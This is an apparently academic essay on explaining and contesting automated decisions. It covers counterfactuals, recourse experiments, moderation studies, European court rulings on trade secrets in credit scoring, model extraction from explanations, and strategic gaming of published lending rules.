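Huang and Grote are more optimistic about one kind of case, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. A job applicant who would have got the interview if she had been white can object without showing that she would have been good at the job. It doesn't matter whether her race was the main reason for the rejection or whether changing it was the smallest change that would have reversed the result.

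It can be hard for a rejected applicant to get the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. An employer's model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking combinations of characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can easily leave out the one that shows discrimination.

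A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him see this if he knows a lot about nutrition and blood disorders.

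These two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse the decision. A suspicious counterfactual might justify reviewing a file without settling the outcome. But most models make errors somewhere, so if any error near an applicant's case were enough for a review, almost every refused applicant could demand one.

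### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence about the person's own case: equally good models that give different results for her, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model didn't use.

Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, including some that are plainly arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about one person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the invented bank replaced its formula with a machine-learning model, trained 100 versions by the same procedure, and found that 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Either approval or refusal is the epistemically correct decision. Whichever it is, the models on the other side are wrong, so if her data are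 accurate,

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})=30\%$$

This figure is only the chance of a wrong decision before the bank picks one of the 100 models. If refusing her is correct, the 30 approving models are wrong and she has no error to complain about. But the bank can't use its model's accuracy to show that the refusal is correct, because the 30 are just as accurate. An applicant could reasonably ask for someone to look at her file when the models split 30 to 70, but would have a much weaker case at 1 to 99.

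Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much the models disagree about their case. The bank would have to draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data, because it could otherwise pick ones that agree with its decision. They accept that training many models is expensive, especially if each has to meet fairness requirements. They reply that if a decision-maker can't help people contest its decisions, whether it should automate them at all may be questionable.

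Wrong data are simpler. If the applicant can prove that her file is wrong, and the bank's own model approves the corrected file, the bank has to reverse the refusal or doubt its own model. For the original formula, the results would be:

| What she can prove | Corrected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment belongs to someone else | 465 | Refused |
| Her debt repayments are 875 euros a month, not 1,000 | 455 | Refused |
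| Both of these | 480 | Approved |
| Both late payments belong to someone else | 490 | Approved |

Correcting either of the first two errors alone would not get her the loan, but correcting both would. A bank that dismisses each complaint because "it would have made no difference" could therefore wrongly refuse her twice. She would also have to know every figure on file.

The last kind of evidence concerns facts that the model didn't use. Suppose both late payments are hers, but she paid late because her employer paid her wages two months late. The formula doesn't include the reason for a late payment, so correcting the data can't help her. A student is in a similar position if software flags her work as cheating and she has early drafts and handwritten notes that the software didn't analyze.

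Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker draws the best possible conclusions from it. Real reviews fall short of that condition because applicants send in only the evidence that helps them, and a loan officer has to guess how much a late wage payment should count. These problems are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they hardly justify refusing to consider it.

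### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask for their own counterfactuals, because nobody can predict which one a person will need. A refused applicant would get a limited number of queries. In each, she could change anything in her record and see what the model would decide. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited queries, mainly so that people can find out whether a mistake in their data affected the decision.

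Three queries would be enough for the applicant at the invented bank. She can use two to learn that disproving one late payment would not change the decision, and the third to test one late payment combined with lower debt repayments. A rejected job applicant could use her queries to check whether a different apparent race or personality test result would change the decision, which an employer would be unlikely to check for her.

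The number of queries is limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about others. But people who get only a few may waste them. Huang and Grote suggest starting with the most plausible suspicion, or spreading the queries over different kinds of features. They compare the applicant to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it is relevant. A good doctor knows what to ask, and they would like case workers to do the same for people who contest decisions. This would be much more helpful than the queries alone, though also much more expensive.

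### Does advice lead to success next time?

An applicant who accepts the refusal needs recourse, a way to obtain a different decision, and researchers usually assume that counterfactuals are the best way to provide it. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested that assumption. Participants recruited online acted as careers advisers to fictional students who had failed to get a paid internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars. Participants chose courses to raise the ratings and tried to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent.

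In the main experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual for each student, meaning an improved CV that would have succeeded, or a list of the three most important skills in order, without numbers. For some students, participants could follow the feedback within two semesters. For others, the timetable meant that following it took three, although a different choice of courses would have worked in two. The model had no data on the timetable, just as a bank's model has no data on an applicant's childcare.

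Two further experiments, each with about 100 people, compared the ranked list with a bar chart of the skills' importance and with a pair of counterfactuals.

| Experiment | Feedback | Successful applications | Semesters needed, feedback fits timetable | Semesters needed, feedback conflicts with timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
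| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Success was not significantly more likely with a single counterfactual than with the list. When the counterfactual conflicted with the timetable, most people followed it anyway, and the student lost almost half a semester on average. With the list, people more often looked for a quicker route. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate considerably, but people tended to follow one of them even when both were slow. Around three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred counterfactuals to the list, so their preferences were a poor guide to how quickly the students succeeded.

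Whether the list was better depends on how long the person can wait. A student about to lose her flat may need the faster route, while someone who can wait might prefer the higher success rate of two counterfactuals. The comparison also favoured the list because Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by their general weight in the model, not by how much each had hurt the particular student. Participants therefore saw the model's criteria in order of importance, which is more useful for planning than the reasons in a typical American refusal letter. The list also covered three of the model's four features, and would be much less helpful if it covered three of several hundred.

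The applicant at the invented bank has reason to distrust a letter that gives only one route to approval. She might have savings the bank doesn't know about that would let her pay off enough debt to qualify at once, but a letter that mentions only late payments wouldn't tell her that this could work.

### What happens after a removed post

Social media offers evidence from real decisions, because people whose posts are removed often post again. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, a site whose communities set and enforce many of their own rules, and linked moderators' explanations for removing posts to what users did next. According to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), the study found that users who received an explanation tended to improve their later posts in that community. A companion survey,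 *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that users who had received an explanation were also more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

Moderators chose who received an explanation, and may have explained more often to users who had made an innocent mistake. Improvement after a removal is also not enough to show that an explanation worked. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) compared users in a Reddit debating community whose comments moderators removed sooner with those whose comments they removed later, and found that removal itself reduced later rule-breaking.

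*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined almost 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It suggests that longer explanations can help with routine violations but backfire with serious ones. Messages from bots were associated with more compliance than messages from human moderators, and users were most likely to hold back from posting after a message from a community's moderators as a team. The study was observational, and only 33 of the 480 wording effects it tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, so its advice on wording is tentative.

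Telling people the rules beforehand may help more than explaining a decision afterwards. In an experiment on Reddit, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested messages that warned users about a rule while they were still writing. The automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of these users' posts. Human moderators did not remove significantly fewer, and they removed posts 17.7% more often among users who submitted something. Perhaps some users gave up and others reworded forbidden posts just enough to get them past the filter.

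This evidence doesn't show whether the removals were correct. If a filter mistakes someone's harmless joke for abuse and she stops joking, she will also have fewer posts removed. Fewer removals are therefore at best a sign of successful recourse. To find out whether its explanations help people contest mistakes, a platform would have to count successful appeals. Outsiders can't easily do this because platforms release data on removals only in aggregate, as *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) notes.

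### How often do people object, and how often do they win?

People who get both their data and some help can get errors corrected, as a study published by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2013 found. About 1,000 people went through their credit reports with an assistant. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a credit bureau to correct something. Only slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, and about one in twenty saw it change by more than 25 points. Like a correction to the applicant's single late payment, most corrections were justified but too small to matter much.

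Without that kind of help, few people may object. Private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme, which covers mostly older people, have to give reasons when they refuse to approve a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of such refusals in 2023, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of those. Both staff and software produce these refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% figure can't be applied to all refusals, but the 88% that nobody appealed probably included more than a few mistakes.

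Neither set of figures isolates the effect of an explanation. To measure that, a lender or insurer would have to randomly assign people to receive different explanations, then compare how many objected and how many objections succeeded. It would also need independent reviewers to check a sample of the refusals that nobody contested, since an explanation that discourages justified objections would otherwise look like a success.

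### Why reasons are not enough

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a 2024 study of how people contest refusals of housing assistance. The researchers interviewed 44 applicants, officials and helpers in cities in the north-eastern United States and in rural southern India. No algorithms were involved. Applicants needed to know why they had been turned down, but knowing the reason was not enough to enable them to contest the refusal. Some were afraid to complain and others didn't know the law. Those who reached a human reviewer could not always speak in a way that officials found convincing, and in India officials sometimes ignored them.

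Lawyers, social workers and charities made the difference by calming people's fears, helping them write an appeal and making sure that officials answered it. In India, charity workers went from door to door, while many American applicants did not know whom to call. A phone number on the refusal letter would help, but Harvard CRCS recommends that agencies ask applicants whether they want to be put in touch with someone who can help.

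If helpers do much of the contesting, explanations should suit them too. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors cared most about information on the procedure and being able to explore the model's predictions themselves. They also wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how a client might feel when reading them. Explanations helped the counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss it with clients, but the study did not examine whether clients won more often.

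Less vulnerable people also want this kind of help. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. The interviewees asked for help understanding and contesting the decision, and wanted to know who was responsible for what.

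Sometimes people have no usable way to contest a decision. Amsterdam tried out a system called Smart Check, which gave welfare applications a risk score and sent those with high scores to staff for closer investigation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the system disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it after mounting criticism. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how fraud detection systems around the world have led agencies to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

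Contesting a decision can succeed only if the reviewer is able and willing to reverse it. Legal rights to human review differ in how far they guarantee this, and little is known about what reviewers do in practice. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, points to a lack of empirical understanding of human involvement, even though regulation often relies on it. If the reviewer at the invented bank may only confirm that 440 is less than 480, the applicant's account of her late wages cannot change the decision. Reviewers also need time for each case, and *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) warns that contestation can create an excessive workload for public agencies.

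If a bank in the European Union takes the full month it normally has to answer an applicant's request for her data, the flat she wanted to buy may be sold before she can write her complaint. It would be better to ask her for information before refusing her. Some American housing authorities in the interview study had to let applicants explain the circumstances of a criminal record before turning them down, and Harvard CRCS suggests that algorithms could request more information when a case is close to the threshold. The invented bank would have to set a wide margin to include an applicant 40 points short. It would be simpler to have every applicant confirm her data, as Huang and Grote recommend, but to do so before the bank calculates a score.

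## What may be withheld as a trade secret?

The bank reveals no secrets by asking the applicant to confirm her data, because she already knows her income and debts. Explaining how it uses that data could reveal more. The bank may want to protect the weights in its formula, the program code, the records of past borrowers it used to fit the model, the list of features and the threshold. A competitor that copied the weights would benefit from the bank's years of lending without having made the bad loans.

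Not everything a company would like to keep quiet is a trade secret. The judges in the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) used the definition in EU Directive 2016/943, under which information qualifies only if:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

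The invented bank's deduction of 25 points per late payment could meet all three conditions. The fact that it counts late payments probably couldn't, since lenders commonly count them. The use of an unusual feature, such as the hour at which someone applies, might qualify. The threshold could qualify until the bank starts printing it in refusal letters. The records of past borrowers also contain those people's personal data, which the law protects separately, for their sake.

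### How European law handles a claim of secrecy

Austrian law used to settle the matter in the company's favour. As a rule, people had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret, and D&B relied on secrecy when it refused to tell CK more about her score. In paragraphs 67 to 76 of its judgment, the Court of Justice replaced that rule with a procedure:

1. The company claims that some of the information it would have to give her is a trade secret or contains other people's data.
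2. It hands that information to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs her right of access against the interests on the other side in this particular case.
4. It decides how much she may see. The result should not be that she gets no information at all.

Giving the material to the authority does not make it public, because the authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy. Member states may not decide the result of the weighing in advance, so the Austrian rule was not permitted.

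The company no longer decides alone what it may withhold as a trade secret, which is a gain for people like CK. But the judgment sets no deadline for the procedure and doesn't list the minimum she must receive, although the Vienna court had asked for such a list. It also leaves unclear whether the company must hand over the material as soon as it refuses her or only after she complains. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that firms claiming secrecy would have to give the authority the material where necessary, and that it could fine firms that did not cooperate. This seems to apply only once a case is open. Someone who is refused information on trade secret grounds and doesn't complain may therefore never have her interests weighed against the company's.

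The conflict between secrecy and explanation is also narrower than companies sometimes suggest. They most want to protect the formula, but a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway. Secrecy matters more when the affected person wants to check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had suggested that the company could show the secret material only to an authority or court, which would verify the company's account. The Court of Justice required the company to hand over the material so that the authority or court could weigh the competing interests, but did not expressly require it to test the explanation as well. An authority that already has the formula could easily do so, and it would be odd not to.

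The Vienna court pointed to a possible model for disputes like CK's that falls between showing her everything and showing her nothing. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, the directive lets courts limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must keep what they learn confidential. The group must include at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers.

### What courts have done since

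German credit bureaus had long relied on a 2014 judgment by the Federal Court of Justice. According to Blasek (2025), the judgment protected the score formula, the general parameters, the weights of individual elements and the make-up of the comparison groups. Lower courts have since reached different conclusions.

In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had unsuccessfully applied to several banks for loans of about 3,000 euros. The regional court ordered the credit bureau to tell her, for each score it had sent to those banks, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, the bureau had to state the score without the whole group. The court did not order the bureau to disclose its method of calculation, because it thought she could do nothing with an algorithm,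 whereas third parties interested in the bureau's secrets could. It saw no sign that the information it ordered would let anyone rebuild the system, and suspected that the bureau's market position depended less on its software than on the many firms that regularly send it data. The point about market position is persuasive, but the claim about rebuilding is weaker because the court heard only the woman and no expert.

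The administrative court in Wiesbaden drew a similar line in late 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had given a woman with no negative entries a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", and she didn't get her 5,000-euro loan. The court let SCHUFA keep its formula and comparison groups secret, but required it to rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes in her data would have altered it. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, reports that SCHUFA must also describe how it used her data. This resolves the doubt left by the English text of the CJEU's judgment in her favour.

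SCHUFA had weakened its own case by announcing a new score with public point values. The judges could not see why it needed to hide the influence of each factor in the old score when it was about to publish this for the new one. They allowed an appeal. The case also shows a risk in the CJEU's procedure, because the Hessian data protection authority had accepted SCHUFA's secrecy argument in 2020, and the woman needed a court to overturn that view five years later.

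Five weeks after the CJEU's ruling, LG München II held in *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025) that the claimant had no right to an explanation because he had not proved that a score had determined any decision. It added that the credit bureau could keep its algorithm secret in any case, citing two German judgments from 2024 but not weighing the interests on each side. This remark was not needed for the result, and it is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's procedure if it means that a company need only invoke secrecy. Another judgment, in the database Gesetze Bayern (2025), also let a company keep its parameters and weights secret, though it may predate the CJEU's ruling.

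A company does not have to justify its secrecy if the claim fails earlier for lack of proof that its score influenced a decision. The Bayreuth court presumed that banks which pay for scores rely on them, unless the bureau shows otherwise. In Munich, the claimant had a refusal letter that mentioned an automated decision, but nothing in it showed that the bureau's score had played a part. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, also requires evidence of a specific decision. In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit bureau to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because such scores can lead to refusals. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment because nobody had established that this score had led to a refusal.

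### A sentence, a dismissal and a blocked account

Courts faced the same conflict before the CJEU did and reached quite different remedies. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a COMPAS risk score. The developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The court let the sentence stand because Eric Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and because the score had not been decisive. But it required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including the developer's refusal to disclose how it weighs the factors. Under this approach, a defendant can dispute errors in the data, such as a conviction that isn't his, but cannot dispute an unreasonable weighting of the factors.

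Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret software when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. Correcting one teacher's data would have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' claim go to trial, but didn't suggest publishing the code. He reasoned that if a public agency cannot combine secret software with a fair procedure, it should give up the policy and let the company keep its secrets. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

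Drivers for the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola asked how software was involved in blocking accounts, deducting pay and allocating work. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled that the firms could not rely on trade secrecy to avoid explaining the automated decisions it identified. It found that withholding everything was disproportionate, given the effect on drivers whom the firms dismissed or penalised without explanation. The court weighed the competing interests, as the CJEU later required, but its ruling did not include the hand-over procedure that the CJEU set out.

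Houston's solution suits public agencies, because the American constitution requires them to follow a fair procedure. Private banks have no such duty under the constitution, so their American applicants depend on statutes. The Colorado General Assembly allows organisations to leave trade secrets out of the disclosures they make from January 2027, as long as they tell the person that they have withheld something. Suppliers can also withhold trade secrets from the organisations that use their software, on the same condition, so a bank may not have the information to pass on. The employee who conducts a human review must know the principal factors behind the output, but need not see code or weights. California's regulations also let organisations omit trade secrets from the notice they give before a decision and from their answer to a later request.

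Neither state requires the organisation to show the alleged secret to anyone before withholding it, which is the main difference from the European procedure. In Colorado, an applicant who doubts the claim can only hope that the attorney general investigates. Borrowers who are refused credit are better off, because the federal duty to state the principal reasons has no exception for trade secrets.

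### How much does an explanation give away?

The invented bank's formula contains five unknown numbers: the starting value and four weights. Suppose the applicant, who scored 440, compares her details and score with those of four other applicants, who each differ from her in one respect. One earns 3,000 euros instead of 2,500 and scores 460, so each euro is worth 0.04 points. Another has a debt ratio of 30% and scores 470, so each percentage point is worth 3 points. The third has a single late payment and scores 465, and the fourth has lived at the same address for five years and scores 455. Together they can work out all four weights, then subtract the net points for her own four factors from 440 to get the starting value of 500.

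Real applicants would rarely differ so neatly, but any five could work out the formula if their records varied enough to solve five equations. If none of them had a late payment, they could not find out how many points one takes off. They would also need to know that the formula adds points up. To discover the ten-year limit, they would need someone who had lived at the same address for longer than that.

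Some letters make the other four people unnecessary:

| What her letter contains | What a competitor learns from the letter and her data |
|---|---|
| Debts and late payments as principal reasons | The bank uses both, and both rank high in whatever comparison it made |
| Whether each of four changes to her debts, late payments or address would have led to approval | Rough limits: removing one late payment gains fewer points than she lacked, and removing two gains enough |
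| The same four changes with the resulting scores, and her own score | The exact weights of debts, late payments and time at the address |
| The points each feature added or took off | The starting value and all four weights |

The third row is the table of variations that the bank could send her under the CJEU's ruling. The bank could protect most of its formula by deleting the column of scores, and she would still know which changes would have got her the loan. The Bayreuth court's order would reveal more of the formula. If leaving out an item means giving it no points, the bank would have to report a score of 340 without her income, 560 without her debts, 490 without her late payments and 430 without her time at the address. Anyone who knew her data could then work out the formula.

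The court may still be right about the credit bureau. If a score gives points for bands of values, one person's letter reveals only the bands she falls into. A competitor would need at least ten letters to copy a table in which one criterion has ten bands, and many more if the criteria also interact.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) studies the same problem for opaque models, using gradients, which show how much the output changes when each feature changes slightly. For a formula like the invented bank's, a single gradient contains every weight. For a simple kind of neural network, the paper proves that the number of gradients needed to copy the network depends on its size, not on how many features it uses. In the paper's experiments, copying models from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying them from predictions alone.

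More recent work copies models using counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. The changed application lies almost exactly on the border between the two, so each explanation reveals a point on that border. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) used these points to train more accurate copies. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, developed algorithms for models built from decision trees, which lenders often use. With enough queries, these algorithms recover the model's decisions perfectly.

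The difficulty in copying a model is asking it enough questions. In this research, the attacker can submit any record and always gets an answer, whereas a refused applicant gets one explanation of one real record, perhaps a month later. To copy an opaque model from explanation letters, a competitor would have to collect a great many of them, along with the data behind them. An online calculator that answers instantly is a much greater risk, even if it only returns a yes or a no.

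### Other people's data

A letter can also expose people who never applied for this loan, such as the past borrower used as a comparison in the bank's refusal letter. If the bank adds that she lived in the same village and had three children, a neighbour may recognise her and learn that she fell behind on her loan. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023) point out that counterfactuals carry this risk too, because some programs pick a real customer who got a better result instead of inventing an altered record. They propose using profiles that fit several people. An artificial record would also work, provided the bank checks that the model approves it.

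A subtler leak is that explanations can reveal whose records trained the model. Models often fit the people in their training data slightly better than everyone else, and explanations can expose the difference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed this for some kinds of feature attribution, and Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) showed it for counterfactuals, using the distance between a person's record and the nearest one with a better outcome. The attacker must already know the person's record, so he learns only that she was in the training data. For an ordinary lending model, this reveals little more than that she once had a loan. It would be much worse if a welfare office had trained the model only on people it had investigated for fraud, because the attacker would learn that she had been investigated.

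CK's case raised the problem more directly, because the Vienna court's expert wanted D&B to list other people's scores. Such a list goes through the same procedure as a trade secret.

### Ways to disclose less

The invented bank could report scores in bands. If it told the applicant that she scored between 430 and 479, and would have scored between 480 and 529 without her two late payments, a competitor would learn only that those payments lowered her score by between 1 and 99 points. One band has to start at the approval threshold, or she could not tell a refusal from an approval. The bands would also hide how close she came to approval, because someone who missed by a single point would get the same band as she did. People find ranges of features easier to use than exact values, but these ranges do not protect the bank as score bands do. If the bank promises approval with at most one late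 payment and a debt ratio of up to 35%, the worst record it would accept scores exactly 480, which gives a competitor a precise equation.

Adding random noise to the figures would hide the weights better, but it would give some applicants false explanations, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain what the bank did.

Huang and Grote recommend allowing people a limited number of queries to contest a decision. These queries reveal little about the model if the answers are only yes or no, since three such answers can distinguish at most eight possibilities. But a thousand applicants with three queries each could pool 3,000 answers. The bank could reduce this risk by requiring each query to start from the applicant's real record and by changing the model from time to time, as long as it keeps the old version for people who are still contesting a decision.

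An independent expert can see everything without the applicant or a competitor seeing any of it. This is the best way to check whether an explanation is true, but only if the expert examines the individual case. According to Blasek, SCHUFA had outside experts assess its scoring and disclosed it to the supervisory authority, but the people it scored still got no meaningful account of their own results. Houston shows that access to code may not be enough either, because the expert must also be able to rerun the decision.

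In the applicant's case, the expert would run her record through the model with and without the late payments. The expert could then confirm or reject the sentence in her letter without revealing the model's weights. An applicant who has just been refused a loan probably couldn't pay for this. It seems fair for the bank to pay, since it is the one asking for secrecy.

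## Does disclosing the criteria let people game the system?

If the applicant who scored 440 learns the invented bank's formula, she can look for ways to gain the 40 points she needs. She could game the formula by claiming to have lived at her address for ten years instead of two. If nobody checks, she scores 480 and gets the loan, but she is no more likely to repay it. She could instead improve her finances by paying off an old loan, which would cut her monthly repayments from 1,000 to 665 euros. That also brings her score to 480, and it leaves her 335 euros more a month for the new loan, so she may well have become a safer borrower.

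A single feature can allow both real improvement and gaming. If a loan applicant borrows from her brother to pay off an old loan, her credit file shows lower debts although she owes as much as before.

Known criteria can also push people into choices that help nobody. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare risk tool that counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps. Families might avoid those services for fear of looking risky. Similarly, the applicant might turn down a better-paid job in another city to keep her points for time at her address.

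### How a lender can plan for gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Each person then looks at her own features $x$ and chooses the features $u$ that suit her best, after allowing for the cost $c(x,u)$ of getting from one to the other:

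$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{u}\,\bigl[f(u)-c(x,u)\bigr]$$

Moving from refusal to approval is worth 2 in this notation, so a refused person changes her features only if she can get approved at a cost below 2. The decision-maker anticipates this and picks the rule that will judge the most people correctly after everyone has responded.

Suppose the loan is worth 300 euros to each applicant, and each extra point costs 10 euros to fake. Anyone less than 30 points short of the 480 threshold will fake the difference. The bank can respond by raising the threshold to 510. Then only people whose true score is above 480 will find it worthwhile to fake their way to 510. The bank approves almost exactly the people it wanted, even though it published the rule.

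This solution is unfair to honest applicants. Someone with a true score of 490 now has to spend 200 euros to fake 20 points, and if she won't lie, she doesn't get the loan. It is also unfair if faking is cheaper for some people, for example because they have a relative whose address they can use.

The bank also needs a rough estimate of how hard faking is. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of that difficulty were well off and people gamed only a little. A more basic limitation is that the model treats every change as gaming. It classifies people by their original features, so the applicant would get no credit for paying off her loan.

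### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to OpenSCHUFA, which tried to reconstruct the secret formula of the old SCHUFA credit score.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a firm guards against gaming and also keeps its rule secret. In the example above, the bank raised its threshold to 510 because it expected qualified applicants to make up the difference. If they don't know the threshold, many won't. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the *price of opacity*:

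$$\text{price of opacity}=\text{error rate when people guess the rule}-\text{error rate when people know it}$$

Secrecy can help the firm when people's wrong guesses happen to correct its mistakes. But in this model, whenever secrecy changes a person's result, it turns an approval into a refusal.

Researchers simulated the effect of keeping the criteria secret, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an online platform where people lend to each other. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results. When the samples were small, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known it. Even when applicants had seen 4,096 cases, their bad guesses still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

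People with few contacts on the platform did worst. One user would have got a loan with her true data. But all except one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule and changed her data in a way that led to a refusal.

The study simulated applicants' behaviour and counted them as creditworthy if Prosper's own risk score was good, not if they had repaid. The result also depends on the firm having raised its threshold because it believed applicants knew the rule. It is therefore a good argument against taking that kind of precaution while keeping the rule secret, but it doesn't show that a secret rule is always less accurate than a public one.

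### Rewarding effort

A bank that wants applicants to improve has to tell them what it rewards. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied when this works, using the example of a teacher who can see students' marks but not how they earned them. With invented numbers, the students' options might look like this:

| One hour spent on | Test mark | Homework mark |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 |
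| Copying homework | 0 | +3 |

If a student's grade depends only on a test, an hour of cheating raises it more than an hour of studying. If the grade is the average of the test and homework marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5, so a student who wants a good grade will study.

If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points instead of 3, no choice of weights would encourage studying. A student could split an hour between the two and gain 2.5 points on each mark, more than she would by studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a rule can encourage a particular kind of effort unless people can swap it for other activities that improve their results more. They also prove that if any reasonable rule can do this, a weighted sum can. A lender therefore doesn't need a complicated model to encourage the right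 behaviour, and the invented bank's simple formula is a suitable type of rule.

The bank could make gaming harder in the same way by measuring debts from both credit files and bank statements. Money borrowed from a brother doesn't appear in a credit file, but the monthly transfers to him appear on bank statements.

These results assume that people understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes that assumption, because a rule may be secret or too complex to understand, or people may misjudge it.

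They also assume that the decision-maker knows which effort is worth encouraging. A teacher can be fairly sure that studying leads to learning, but a bank may not know whether paying off debts makes people more likely to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement a rule $f$ encourages as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ after people respond to }f]-\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ before}]$$

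Here $Y$ is the true outcome, such as 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not. The rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise.

Records of past borrowers can't show on their own whether paying off a loan makes an applicant a safer borrower. Suppose people with low debts repay more often. Low debts may leave them more money for repayments, so paying off her loan would make the applicant safer. Or careful people may both avoid debt and repay what they owe, and paying off one loan wouldn't make her careful. The records could look the same either way. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as working out which variables cause which. The bank could start by helping randomly chosen borrowers reduce their debts and checking whether they repay more often than the others.

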